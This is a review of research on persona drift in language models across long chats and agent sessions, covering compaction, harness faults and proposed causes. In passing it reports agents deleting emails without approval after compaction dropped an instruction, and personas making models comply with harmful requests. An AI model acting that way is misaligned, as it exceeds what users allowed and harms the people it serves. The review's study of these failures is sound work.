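*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing the user's messages in advance. The study tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role even if the user asked whether it was an AI. Each model also received the same messages with no persona, as a baseline.

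Every conversation had 102 rounds and was one of two types. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In goal-oriented ones, the user asked for things that real people had requested from chatbots, such as a shortbread recipe or an explanation of how kidneys work.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points. For a conversation of t rounds, the cut points are

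$$k_i=\left\lfloor\frac{i\,t}{9}\right\rfloor,\qquad i=0,1,\dots,9$$

which for 102 rounds gives 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102. At each point they gave the model the same set of tests, with the conversation so far as its history. One test was an interview version of a Big Five questionnaire. Others asked about the character's background, gave general instructions, or mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script. Separately, a judge model rated replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in role.

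| Measure | Persona-directed conversations | Goal-oriented conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in role | Worse than at the start only in the final rounds | Worse from round 7, with no recovery |
| Big Five profile | Moves towards the baseline | Moves further towards the baseline |
| Answers about the character's background | Worse at every later cut point | Worse at every later cut point |
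| General instructions | Improve until they match the baseline | Improve at first, then decline |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Rise | Rise, but less |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Rise | Fall |

The type of conversation made a large difference. By round 14, replies in the goal-oriented conversations were significantly less faithful to the character than those in the interviews, even when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens. An interviewer keeps asking the character about itself, and each answer adds more text in the character's voice. A request for a recipe isn't about the character, and the model can satisfy it with a plain answer in its default style, which adds no text in that voice. Nearly all of Larkfield's conversations are goal-oriented, the type in which personas fade sooner.

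Even the longest conversations fit within the models' context windows. The longest for each model contained between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens and filled 9 to 73 per cent of its window. If rounds are roughly equal in length, the decline by round 7 came after fewer than 8,000 tokens. A larger context window would therefore not have prevented the decline.

The replies also became more like the baseline instead of simply getting worse. The researchers checked this with a program that finds sets of words that distinguish one group of texts from another. At the start, "Gaston" together with "fights" marked Gemini's replies as Gaston, and "As an AI" marked its replies without a persona. As the conversations went on, the character's patterns became rarer and the baseline's more common. At the end, the program found 41 per cent fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start, so the average persona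 had weakened considerably but had not disappeared.

This return to the default can make a model safer, because models with a persona were initially more likely than the baseline to comply with harmful requests. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to cause someone the most pain, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. It also became stricter about harmless questions. As the witch Mary Sibley, it first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show and later declined to. In an application that depends on its persona, the change can make it fail at its purpose even if every answer is correct. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor who is supposed to ask guiding questions but gradually starts explaining the answers.

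The table's rows are not equally reliable, because the judge model graded some tasks better than others. One of the researchers checked it by grading 250 items by hand. The two sets of grades agreed on 98 per cent of refusals. On the ratings of knowledge, style and role, they matched exactly 64 per cent of the time and came within one point 94 per cent of the time. On general instructions, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. The apparent improvement in following general instructions is therefore much less certain than the loss of character.

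The conversations were also artificial. The goal-oriented ones switched to an unrelated subject every round, and the user never reacted to a reply. A real customer would stay on one problem for longer, and might complain if the assistant's manner changed. A conversation of more than 100 rounds is longer than 99.99 per cent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, but seven rounds is a plausible length for a support chat.

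### Cold and sarcastic assistants

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested a "cold" persona, which is closer to Larkfield's terse assistant than a vampire is. It had to be helpful but distant and to avoid empathy, flattery and any suggestion of being human. They also tested a sarcastic persona and the default. A language model wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Three models answered every script under all three conditions, which produced 90,000 replies.

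A judge model scored each reply on 7-point scales. Because the user's messages were identical, Reani and colleagues could compare every reply with the default reply to the same message:

$$D_i=\left|Y_i^{\text{persona}}-Y_i^{\text{default}}\right|$$

Here Y is the score and i is the message. If the default reply scores 5 for empathy and the cold one scores 2, the distance is 3. For the cold persona they averaged the distances for empathic language and humanlike presentation. For the sarcastic one they averaged harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness. These were the average distances in the first 33 rounds and in the late rounds:

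| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini lost about 60 per cent of the distance between their sarcastic and default replies, while Gemini lost only 4 per cent, so a persona does not always fade over a long conversation. In a separate test, Gemini was the only one of the three to adopt a deliberately harmful persona, and it did so in all 100 trials. A persona may last longer where training pushes less strongly against it, but three models are too few to establish this.

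The cold persona faded less than the sarcastic one on DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, and on all three models it lost between 15 and 28 per cent of its distance from the default replies. On DeepSeek, part of this loss came from the default replies getting cooler. The cold replies' scores for empathy and humanlike presentation each rose by 0.82 points over 100 rounds, but the average distance shrank by 1.15, so the default replies must have cooled by about 0.3 points over the same messages. Comparing only the two endpoints would have mixed the fading of the prompted persona with this small shift in the default one.

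Both personas faded faster in the finance, medical and mental health scripts than in the entertainment ones. Over 100 rounds, the cold persona's distance fell by 0.62 in the more serious subjects and by 0.29 in entertainment. A customer worried about money may get more reassurance from Larkfield's assistant than the company wanted.

The result for empathy is more reliable than the one for humanlike presentation, because the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.97 for empathy but only 0.54 for humanlike presentation. The experiment also used a sliding window, which shortens the history by dropping older messages. The persona might fade at a different rate in an application that resends the whole conversation, because the model could still imitate its early, in-character replies.

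### Does a larger model hold a persona better?

In the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, larger models lost less of the persona between the first round and the last, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*. They had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists had used to create closeness between strangers. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the agents filled in 14 questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotion, with 40 scales in total. Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant change on 23 of the 40 scales, compared with only 7 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger versions of Mixtral and Qwen also changed more than smaller ones.

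However, none of the nine models in this comparison had a persona prompt, so the result concerns drift in the default persona. Choi and colleagues attribute it to larger models making up regrets and family memories, which became part of the context and could influence later answers. Small models tended to answer that they were an AI and then explain the subject in general terms. Skill at playing a part could help a model maintain an assigned character, but also make it more likely to slip into one of its own when none is assigned.

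Choi and colleagues did give personas to two of the models:

| Model | No persona | Outgoing, goal-oriented persona | Emotionally sensitive persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 40 scales steady | 2 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

A persona appears to have steadied Llama and made little difference to GPT-4o. But each persona condition had only 10 conversations, compared with 20 for each model without a persona, so a real change was harder to detect. The first questionnaire also came after 12 questions, by which point the personas in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' goal-oriented conversations had already slipped.

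Few persona experiments have tested the best current models. The most recent commercial model in the experiments covered here is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 newer models, but it follows the default persona, rather than a prompted one, through long coding sessions. The trend with model size suggests that a prompted persona should last longer in today's products than in the tests, though how much longer is unknown.

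### Which parts of a persona fade first?

The studies use different scales, so they support only a rough order in which the parts of a persona fade. Its manner during ordinary tasks fades early, by about round 7. The finer details of a character also fade early. By round 11, the first point measured after the start, the models' Big Five profiles had already moved away from the character's, and their answers about its background had worsened. This happened even in the interviews, where the replies still sounded in character. The models' extra willingness to answer harmful requests had also begun to fade by then.

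Abrasive styles seem to fade more than restrained ones, though Gemini's sarcasm lasted. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models also gradually stopped following constraints that users had set and returned to their default responses. Their own experiment tests remedies over 28 turns.

A chatbot keeps speaking as its character longest when the conversation is about the character. In the interviews, the ratings for knowledge, style and staying in role fell significantly only near the end of 102 rounds. A chatbot may therefore give the right name and describe its persona accurately long after its answers to practical questions have started to sound like the default. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a similar split in long-running agents after the persona text is no longer in the system prompt. The conversation still contains the persona, but the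 model no longer speaks as that character.

Larkfield can therefore test for drift by inserting an ordinary question about an invoice at rounds 1, 10, 20 and 40 of recorded conversations. It would learn little by asking the assistant in round 40 what style it is supposed to use. Larkfield can score the answers to the invoice question for length, exclamation marks and formality, as it would after an edit to the prompt. Running the same conversations without the system prompt would show whether any change is a return to the model's default style.

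## What happens to a persona in agents that run for hours or days?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser and reading each result before the next step. The program around the model, called a harness, carries out the tool calls, assembles the context and saves the session. If Larkfield set an agent to check a year's invoices overnight, a person might type one instruction and the agent might take thousands of steps. Nearly everything in its context would be invoices, error messages and its own notes.

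A session this long eventually fills the context window. The harness then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter summary. It may also stop the session and resume it hours later, rebuilding the context when it does. The persona can change because of what the agent reads while it works, or because the harness leaves the text that set the persona out of the summary or the rebuilt context.

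### The default persona in real coding sessions

*ContextEcho* tests whether the default persona changes while an agent works. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions, most of them software projects, from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

The researchers keep their test questions out of the session's history, as Li and colleagues did with long chats. They copy the context at a chosen step, ask a question on the copy and discard the copy. They also ask the same question after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and turns. The comparison shows whether real work has an effect beyond that of a long context.

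Their main set has five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each reply from 0 to 3. A reply that disclaims personal preferences, as an assistant typically does, gets 3, and one that states a preference without any hedging gets 0. The drift gap at step t is

$$\Delta(t)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left(\bar J_{t,p}^{\text{filler}}-\bar J_{t,p}^{\text{real}}\right)$$

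where P is the set of questions and J̄ is the average score for question p. A positive gap means that the model sounds less like its usual assistant after real work than after filler. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, a gap of 0.83.

In one reply after filler text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began, "I don't have personal preferences or favorites in the way humans do", and the reply scored 3. At step 4,794 of a real session, it simply chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", and that reply scored 0.

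The researchers ran 23 models from ten organizations on one Claude Code session of 9,643 steps, measuring all but one at 12 points. Seventeen had an average gap of at least 0.30 between their scores after filler and after real work. Neither a model's developer nor whether it reasoned before answering predicted the size of the gap. A model with a gap near zero isn't always reserved. Claude Opus 4.1 stated preferences freely after both filler and real work, scoring about 0.9 each time.

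The models mostly kept their identity. Among six models that shifted, the average gap was 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?" and 0.63 for questions such as "Are we friends?" An agent that has shifted this way still gives its own name but talks more like a colleague with opinions.

The shift appears early in a session rather than building up over hours. In tests on all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 already showed the gap at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and the gap shrank slightly afterwards. In the 9,643-step session, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25.

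Compaction made little difference. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had decided in advance to count as no meaningful change. One plausible reason is that an agent soon fills its context with new work. In the 9,643-step session, the researchers took each later snapshot about 100 steps after the compaction.

The gap varied widely among the newer models added in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest of any model with a full set of measurements, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

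### How much of the shift is real?

The size of the gap depends heavily on which model judges the replies. For Sonnet 5 on the full set of sessions, the main judge gave an average gap of 0.17, but four other judge models gave lower figures, the lowest being −0.12. A negative figure means the replies sounded more like the usual assistant after real work. Combining all five judges gave 0.04, or about 1 per cent of the scale.

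Judges agreed more about which models shifted most. Every judge found larger shifts in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. For 19 models at a late point in the 9,643-step session, the main judge and GPT-5 both put the average gap at 0.32. A program that counted features such as hedging phrases and paragraph breaks also detected the change. There is good evidence that some models change their manner during agent work, but the average size of the change is uncertain.

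Another weakness of the 17 out of 23 figure is that the session came from Claude Code. The other companies' models were given Claude's replies as if they were their own, so part of their shift may be imitation of Claude. The researchers did not test all 23 models on sessions that the models had produced themselves.

The shift also doesn't depend on the history of a particular session. Substituting an unrelated real session, or shuffling the original one, changed the gap by less than 0.02. Any stretch of real agent work seems to have much the same effect, which fits with how early the shift appears. The shift therefore doesn't come from the agent growing familiar with its user over time.

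For users, the most visible problem appeared when instructions specified the format loosely. The researchers told four Claude models to output one shell command with no introduction. Depending on the model, compliance was 18 to 53 percentage points lower after real work than after filler. At one late point, Sonnet 4.6's replies after real work were nearly 14 times as long as those after filler. But its replies didn't change when the instruction fixed the exact output, such as a single word or a given line of JSON. Newer models often met strict format requirements even after long sessions.

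### The 78-token anchor

The researchers also tried to reverse the shift by inserting a short exchange once after the session history. The exchange is about 78 tokens long and has two user messages, each followed by a scripted assistant reply. In the first message, the user tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. In the second, the user asks for shell commands on a single line and gives an example.

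To check whether the wording mattered, they built placebos with the same four turns and no persona content. One asked for bare unit conversions, such as two kilometres into metres. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5, with the two measures taken on different sets of sessions:

| Text inserted after real work | Assistant manner (0–3) | Format instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 82.1% |
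| Unit-conversion placebo | 2.00 | 89.4% |
| Anchor | 2.91 | 90.2% |

The placebo did as well as the anchor on format, within the margin of error, so any short, orderly exchange may make a model more careful about layout. The improvement in format faded for both. Only the anchor brought the assistant's manner close to the top of the scale, and that effect was still there 100 messages later.

The scores overstate the anchor's advantage on manner, because the anchor's text supplies the answers to some of the test questions. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will probably disclaim them when asked what kind of code it finds most beautiful. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler, 0.93 after real work and 2.77 with the anchor, so the anchor made the model more reserved than its default. That may suit an operator who wants a reserved agent, but it makes the anchor another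 prompted persona instead of a cure for drift.

### Following a rule while writing code

Operators also need to know whether an agent keeps following instructions to do things its default persona would never do. Coding agents usually get such instructions from a project file such as CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule that every new or changed function must begin with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Without the file, the models never added the comment.

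In the main group of sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 per cent with each function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80 per cent chance of following the rule (odds of 4 to 1) would have about a 69 per cent chance ten functions later (odds of about 2.25 to 1).

This average covers large differences between tasks. The odds fell by about 17 per cent per function when the agent built an analytics page, but showed no steady decline when it added a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, after which the agent still followed the rule 55 per cent of the time. Neither the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference.

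McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it. Each session consisted of a single request, so the result doesn't extend to days of work. A fixed comment is also closer to Larkfield's ban on exclamation marks than to a whole character. Still, compliance fell even though the instruction remained available throughout these short sessions.

### What compaction leaves out

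Compaction can remove an instruction altogether. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that many harnesses start compaction when the context window is about 90 to 95 per cent full. In the harness used in the paper, the model writes a summary of its work. The harness then opens a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

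After compaction, a persona in the system prompt returns word for word, but one that the user set in conversation returns only if the summary mentions it. Suppose a bookkeeper at Larkfield tells the overnight agent, "Keep your notes dry, no jokes." If the summary lists the invoices checked and the errors found but omits that request, the agent no longer has it. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, information that compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps.

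In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens to users' standing instructions. They placed an instruction at the start of a long history, usually about 100,000 tokens, and had a judge model check whether it was still present after compaction. On average, 17 per cent of the instructions survived. Preferences tended to survive better than other kinds, but even the best of the openly available summarizing models kept only 36 per cent of them. More instructions survived in shorter histories, with about 90 per cent surviving in one set of 10,000-token histories.

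The losses changed what agents did. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

Many of the models in that study were small. Salle and colleagues tested stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary already left out about one of the three rules. In real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

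Yet forcing compaction earlier, and so more often, barely changed the task scores of the two models with million-token context windows. The agents could reread their own files to see what they had done, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The same is true of a requested tone. An agent can't recover an instruction to avoid jokes from a folder of corrected invoices. If Larkfield checked only whether the invoices were right, it would not notice that the instruction had been lost.

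A summary also removes the agent's earlier in-character replies, which are evidence about who is speaking under the Bayesian account. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, point out that the summary restates the work in another voice, and they list the loss of an established tone among users' complaints about compaction. Their experiment measured whether a coding agent kept to a plan it had already chosen. Without compaction, it did so in all 15 runs. With compaction, keeping the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word preserved the plan about twice as often as an ordinary summary did. Keeping in-character replies might also help preserve tone, but none of these compaction experiments tested that.

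This is why compaction can damage a prompted persona but be harmless to the default one. The default persona comes from the weights, so the summary doesn't need to preserve it. Whether a prompted persona survives depends on where the text that set it was placed.

### The agent that stopped speaking as Paul

Text in the system prompt is safe only if the harness sends the system prompt every time. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent called Paul received an ordinary greeting from its user on Discord, a chat service. It replied that it couldn't send messages on Discord and referred to Paul as somebody else. When the user objected, it seemed to return to normal. David Fraile Navarro investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

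Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customized version of OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents. Between conversations, the harness sent Paul scheduled "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check whether anything needed attention. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had displaced the persona. But in 46 tests with the persona text in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation, the agent never failed.

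The cause was in the harness, which added the persona text to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a reconstructed session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters in the first request to 27,478 in the second, although the conversation history was intact. After the first turn, the model had therefore received every heartbeat and user message without the persona text.

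Fraile Navarro then varied the persona text and the preceding messages separately:

| Persona text on the tested turn | What came before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent again | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Missing | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| Missing | A human exchange rich in the persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Missing, then restored | Heartbeats | 10 of 10 sessions rescued |

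A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, failed to recognize that the user was writing to it, or answered the user with the code meant for heartbeats (routine checks). All ten sessions without the persona text failed after a single heartbeat, and more heartbeats did not raise the failure rate, so the persona did not fade gradually. Without the text, it depended on the latest exchange, and one heartbeat was usually enough to end it.

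### A persona in the history and a persona in use

After each failure, Fraile Navarro sent the correction that the user had sent in February. It restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions, and an agent could resume ordinary conversation without resuming the persona. In a further test, agents that seemed to have recovered were asked "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul. The rest identified themselves as Claude, sometimes adding that Paul was the name of the bot. All 17 agents that had the persona text throughout answered as Paul.

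For those figures, Fraile Navarro sorted the replies by whether the agent spoke as Paul or as the underlying model. This replaced the original plan because many replies mentioned both. Sorting them as originally planned gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the change.

The history contained enough information for an agent to describe Paul, but that information doesn't determine who "I" refers to in the next reply. Fraile Navarro calls a persona "represented" when it is present only as information and "enacted" when the model speaks as that persona. In these sessions, the persona text in the system prompt reliably kept Paul enacted. Without that text, a conversation full of Paul's own voice could keep him enacted for a while.

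The Bayesian account offers one explanation. Once the persona text is gone, a rich exchange in Paul's voice is still evidence for Paul, but a heartbeat reply has almost nothing to distinguish Paul from Claude. The experiment can't confirm this, because the human exchange both came from a person and had more personal content than the heartbeat, and either difference could have mattered. The remaining system prompt was also Claude Code's, so the agents may have fallen back on the harness's identity as well as the model's default.

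Such a change can go unnoticed in ordinary conversation. When Fraile Navarro removed the name "Paul" from the user's greeting, none of ten agents without the persona text showed any confusion, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked. The delivery software could also hide the problem, because it removed the heartbeat code before sending a reply. For 9 of the 37 failed replies, the user would have received nothing.

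The experiments covered one model and one combination of harnesses, and they compressed the heartbeats into a short time, so they don't show how a persona holds up over real days. Another OpenClaw user reported the same fault three months later, and the developers made resending the persona text the default but kept the old behaviour as an option. Users have reported similar losses on resumed sessions in Claude Code and another harness, Pi.

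Larkfield can check for this fault by recording what its harness sends to the model and comparing the system prompt before and after a session resumes. Talking to the agent is less reliable. The ordinary invoice question that reveals gradual fading could miss a change like Paul's, so Larkfield would also need to ask the resumed agent who it is.

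## What causes the drift?

Paul's persona disappeared because a software fault stopped the harness from sending the persona text. Most of the drift researchers have measured has no such simple cause. Prompted personas fade even while their text is still in the context, and default personas shift in models that never had any persona text. Four explanations have some evidence, and they predict different patterns.

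| Explanation | What moves the persona | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attention decay | The system prompt gets a shrinking share of attention | Gradual fading towards the default, at a rate that depends on length |
| Accumulated evidence | Everything in the context counts as a clue to who is speaking | Movement towards whichever character the text resembles |
| The latest message | The model responds to what the user has just written | Quick shifts that a change of subject can reverse |
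| A stable state | The model tends to return to a certain level or style | Change at first, then levelling off |

Leins and colleagues list two other possible contributors: a weak ability to suppress competing text, and training that rewards replies people like.

### Attention decay

A model's attention weights add up to 1, so the system prompt shares that total with every new token. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token system prompt would get half of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 5 per cent in a context of 10,000.

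In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, an earlier version of their paper on chatbots talking to each other, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the actual share of attention that went to the system prompt. They followed one attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) through 12 conversations with LLaMA-2 7B. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If attention were spread evenly, the share would also fall during a reply, because the model's own words would dilute the prompt as much as the user's do.

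Li and colleagues explain this with a geometric argument about cones. If two arrows start from the same point on a sheet of paper, adding positive multiples of them gives every direction in the wedge between them and none outside it. A convex cone is the equivalent of that wedge in more dimensions. In their simplified transformer, the vectors of the system prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone. Attention takes averages with positive weights, so if the value matrices don't push vectors out of the cone, the vectors of the tokens the model writes will also lie in or near it. That would keep attention to the prompt steady within a reply. The user's words don't come from the model, so their vectors can point outside the cone. When they do, the cone widens, the prompt's original part of it becomes relatively small, and attention to the prompt drops.

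The argument has a problem when applied to LLaMA-2 70B, the model in which Li and colleagues measured drift. They prove that if user tokens point in random directions, the cone will almost certainly fill the whole space after about 4D tokens, where D is the number of dimensions. LLaMA-2 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 32,768 tokens, but the model's context window holds only 4,096. The cone can't fill the space within that window, because it takes at least D + 1 vectors, or 8,193, to reach every direction by adding positive multiples of them.

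Another of their results doesn't require the cone to fill the space:

$$\frac{\text{volume of the prompt's cone}}{\text{volume of the widened cone}}\lesssim\varepsilon^{\,d_2-d_1}$$

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions before and after the user's words arrive, and ε is the small distance by which vectors may stray from the cone. If ε is 0.1, three new dimensions shrink the prompt's relative volume to roughly a thousandth. But this volume doesn't determine how much attention the prompt gets. A model could keep most of its attention on the prompt even inside a very wide cone, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't track where the tokens lie within it. The proof therefore makes the drop between replies plausible but doesn't derive it.

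The connection between attention and drift is also loose. Li and colleagues measured attention in the 7-billion-parameter model and drift in the 70-billion one, and describe the result as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. They then tried to establish a cause by increasing the prompt's share of attention. Their method, split-softmax, replaces that share, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 0.10 rises to about 0.32. The larger model then followed its prompt better over 16-turn conversations, but the method did best in the early turns, and repeating the prompt worked better in the later ones. If lost attention were the main cause, restoring it should help most after most of it has gone. Extra attention might also help a model follow any instruction, even if something else had weakened it.

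Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's influence more directly. The experiment gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same passage of human-written text, and compared the model's internal states as it read. Because the passage was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. After t tokens, the difference had shrunk approximately in proportion to

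$$t^{-\alpha}$$

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers of trained models. If α is 0.6, a passage ten times as long leaves about a quarter of the difference. Two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as two sentences that differed by one word. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution, the fading stopped in models at an early stage of training. This is better evidence than Li and colleagues had that a growing context can weaken a prompt. It comes from small models, however, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

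Xiang also found that attention shares alone are a misleading measure of influence. Trained models often put a lot of attention on the first token, which carries little information about the prompt's content. In tests on conversations, a boost that grew with the length of the context improved instruction-following no more than a constant boost of the same average size. If growing dilution were the reason the instructions lost influence, the growing boost should have worked better.

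Attention decay correctly predicts that a prompted persona will drift toward the model's unprompted behavior, since the prompt loses influence. But this effect depends on the amount of text, so it can't explain why the personas tested by Luz de Araujo and colleagues faded faster during ordinary tasks than during interviews with the same number of tokens. Those conversations differed in subject matter.

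### Accumulated evidence

The Bayesian account does predict that difference, because replies in the character's voice are evidence that the character is speaking and plain answers in the default style are evidence against it.

In the earlier example, Larkfield's system prompt put the odds at 11:1 that the formal character was speaking. Suppose the customer now chats for four turns and the assistant relaxes a little each time. If the text of each turn is twice as likely with the default character as with the formal one, each turn halves the odds:

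| Casual turns | Odds for the formal character | Its probability | Chance that the next reply opens with "Hi!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 92% | 6% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 85% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.75 | 73% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 58% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 41% | 36% |

After four turns the default has become the more probable speaker, although the system prompt hasn't changed.

Real models probably discount repeated evidence. In the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, N examples count as only N^(1−α). If α were 0.5 and the first casual turn still halved the odds, four turns would lower them to 2.75 instead of 0.69, and the default would need about twelve turns to take the lead. Setting the odds to 1 in their equation gives the number of examples at which the model switches:

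$$N^{*}=\left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where b is negative for a persona the model rarely shows by default. Activation steering changes b, and across different strengths of steering the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

Evidence from inside the model supports this. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* found that a model's internal state moved towards the persona whose statements filled the context, even after the researchers subtracted the average for three personas with the same number of statements. The subtraction removed the effect of length, so the content of the text mattered as well as the amount.

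Accumulated evidence can also explain why a chatbot moves away from the default, as when Li and colleagues' chatbots picked up their partners' personas. But imitation wasn't the only cause of the drift, because a chatbot still lost its own persona when its partner had none to copy.

This account has two problems. Bigelow and colleagues studied how a model takes on a persona, and a persona that a system prompt set and a conversation then weakened may behave differently. Also, unless someone measures in advance how strongly each turn counts, the account can explain any drift by pointing to clues that nobody noticed. Asvin G.'s method of comparing a text's probability with and without the persona prompt could supply that measurement.

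The third problem is that a model's in-character replies should reinforce its persona. Yet in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interviews, the models' personality profiles moved towards the baseline while their replies still sounded in character. Something besides the visible text must have been weakening the persona, and attention decay is a reasonable candidate.

Drift in Paul's case doesn't seem to build up steadily either. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, more heartbeats changed the form of the failure but not how often it happened. The agent answered its user with only the heartbeat code in 5 of 10 sessions after one heartbeat and in none of 10 after fifteen, as more agents explained in words that they weren't Paul.

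### The latest message

Most of what is known about how default personas drift in ordinary conversation comes from Lu and colleagues. They had three frontier models play users who talked with the three open models from their role-playing tests, this time without a system prompt. Each pairing had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. After every reply, Lu and colleagues calculated the model's position on the Assistant Axis.

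In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the default persona's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted far from it. This happened with all three models, whichever model played the user.

Lu and colleagues then tried to predict the model's position in its next reply from the user's latest message alone, using vectors that represent the meaning of 15,000 messages. The predictions explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

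They also grouped the messages by their effect:

| Moved the model away from the default | Kept it near the default |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings | Requests for a well-defined task |
| Demanding to know what its experience is like | Technical questions |
| Asking for writing in a particular voice | Editing and refining a text |
| Disclosing painful feelings | Practical how-to questions |

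The regression is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears. Its messages came from very different kinds of conversation, so a program could predict much of the variation just by recognizing whether the subject was code or grief. The low figure for change could also arise because neighbouring messages in a conversation resemble each other, which would make the true changes small and mostly random. Lu and colleagues note that the user's message depends on what came before. A firmer test would vary the last message while keeping the history the same, or vary the history while keeping the last message the same.

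One of their case studies comes closer to this. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, which moved it far from the default. A question about the broker's background moved it further. Questions such as how a hobby trader should do research moved it back, eventually into the default range. Qwen had answered the earlier unethical requests, but in half of the reruns it now refused to explain how to get a fake passport. Lu and colleagues describe the default here as an "attractor". The case also suggests that prompted personas fade during ordinary tasks because requests for practical help bring out the default assistant. However, it is only one conversation, and the role came from a user's message instead of a system prompt.

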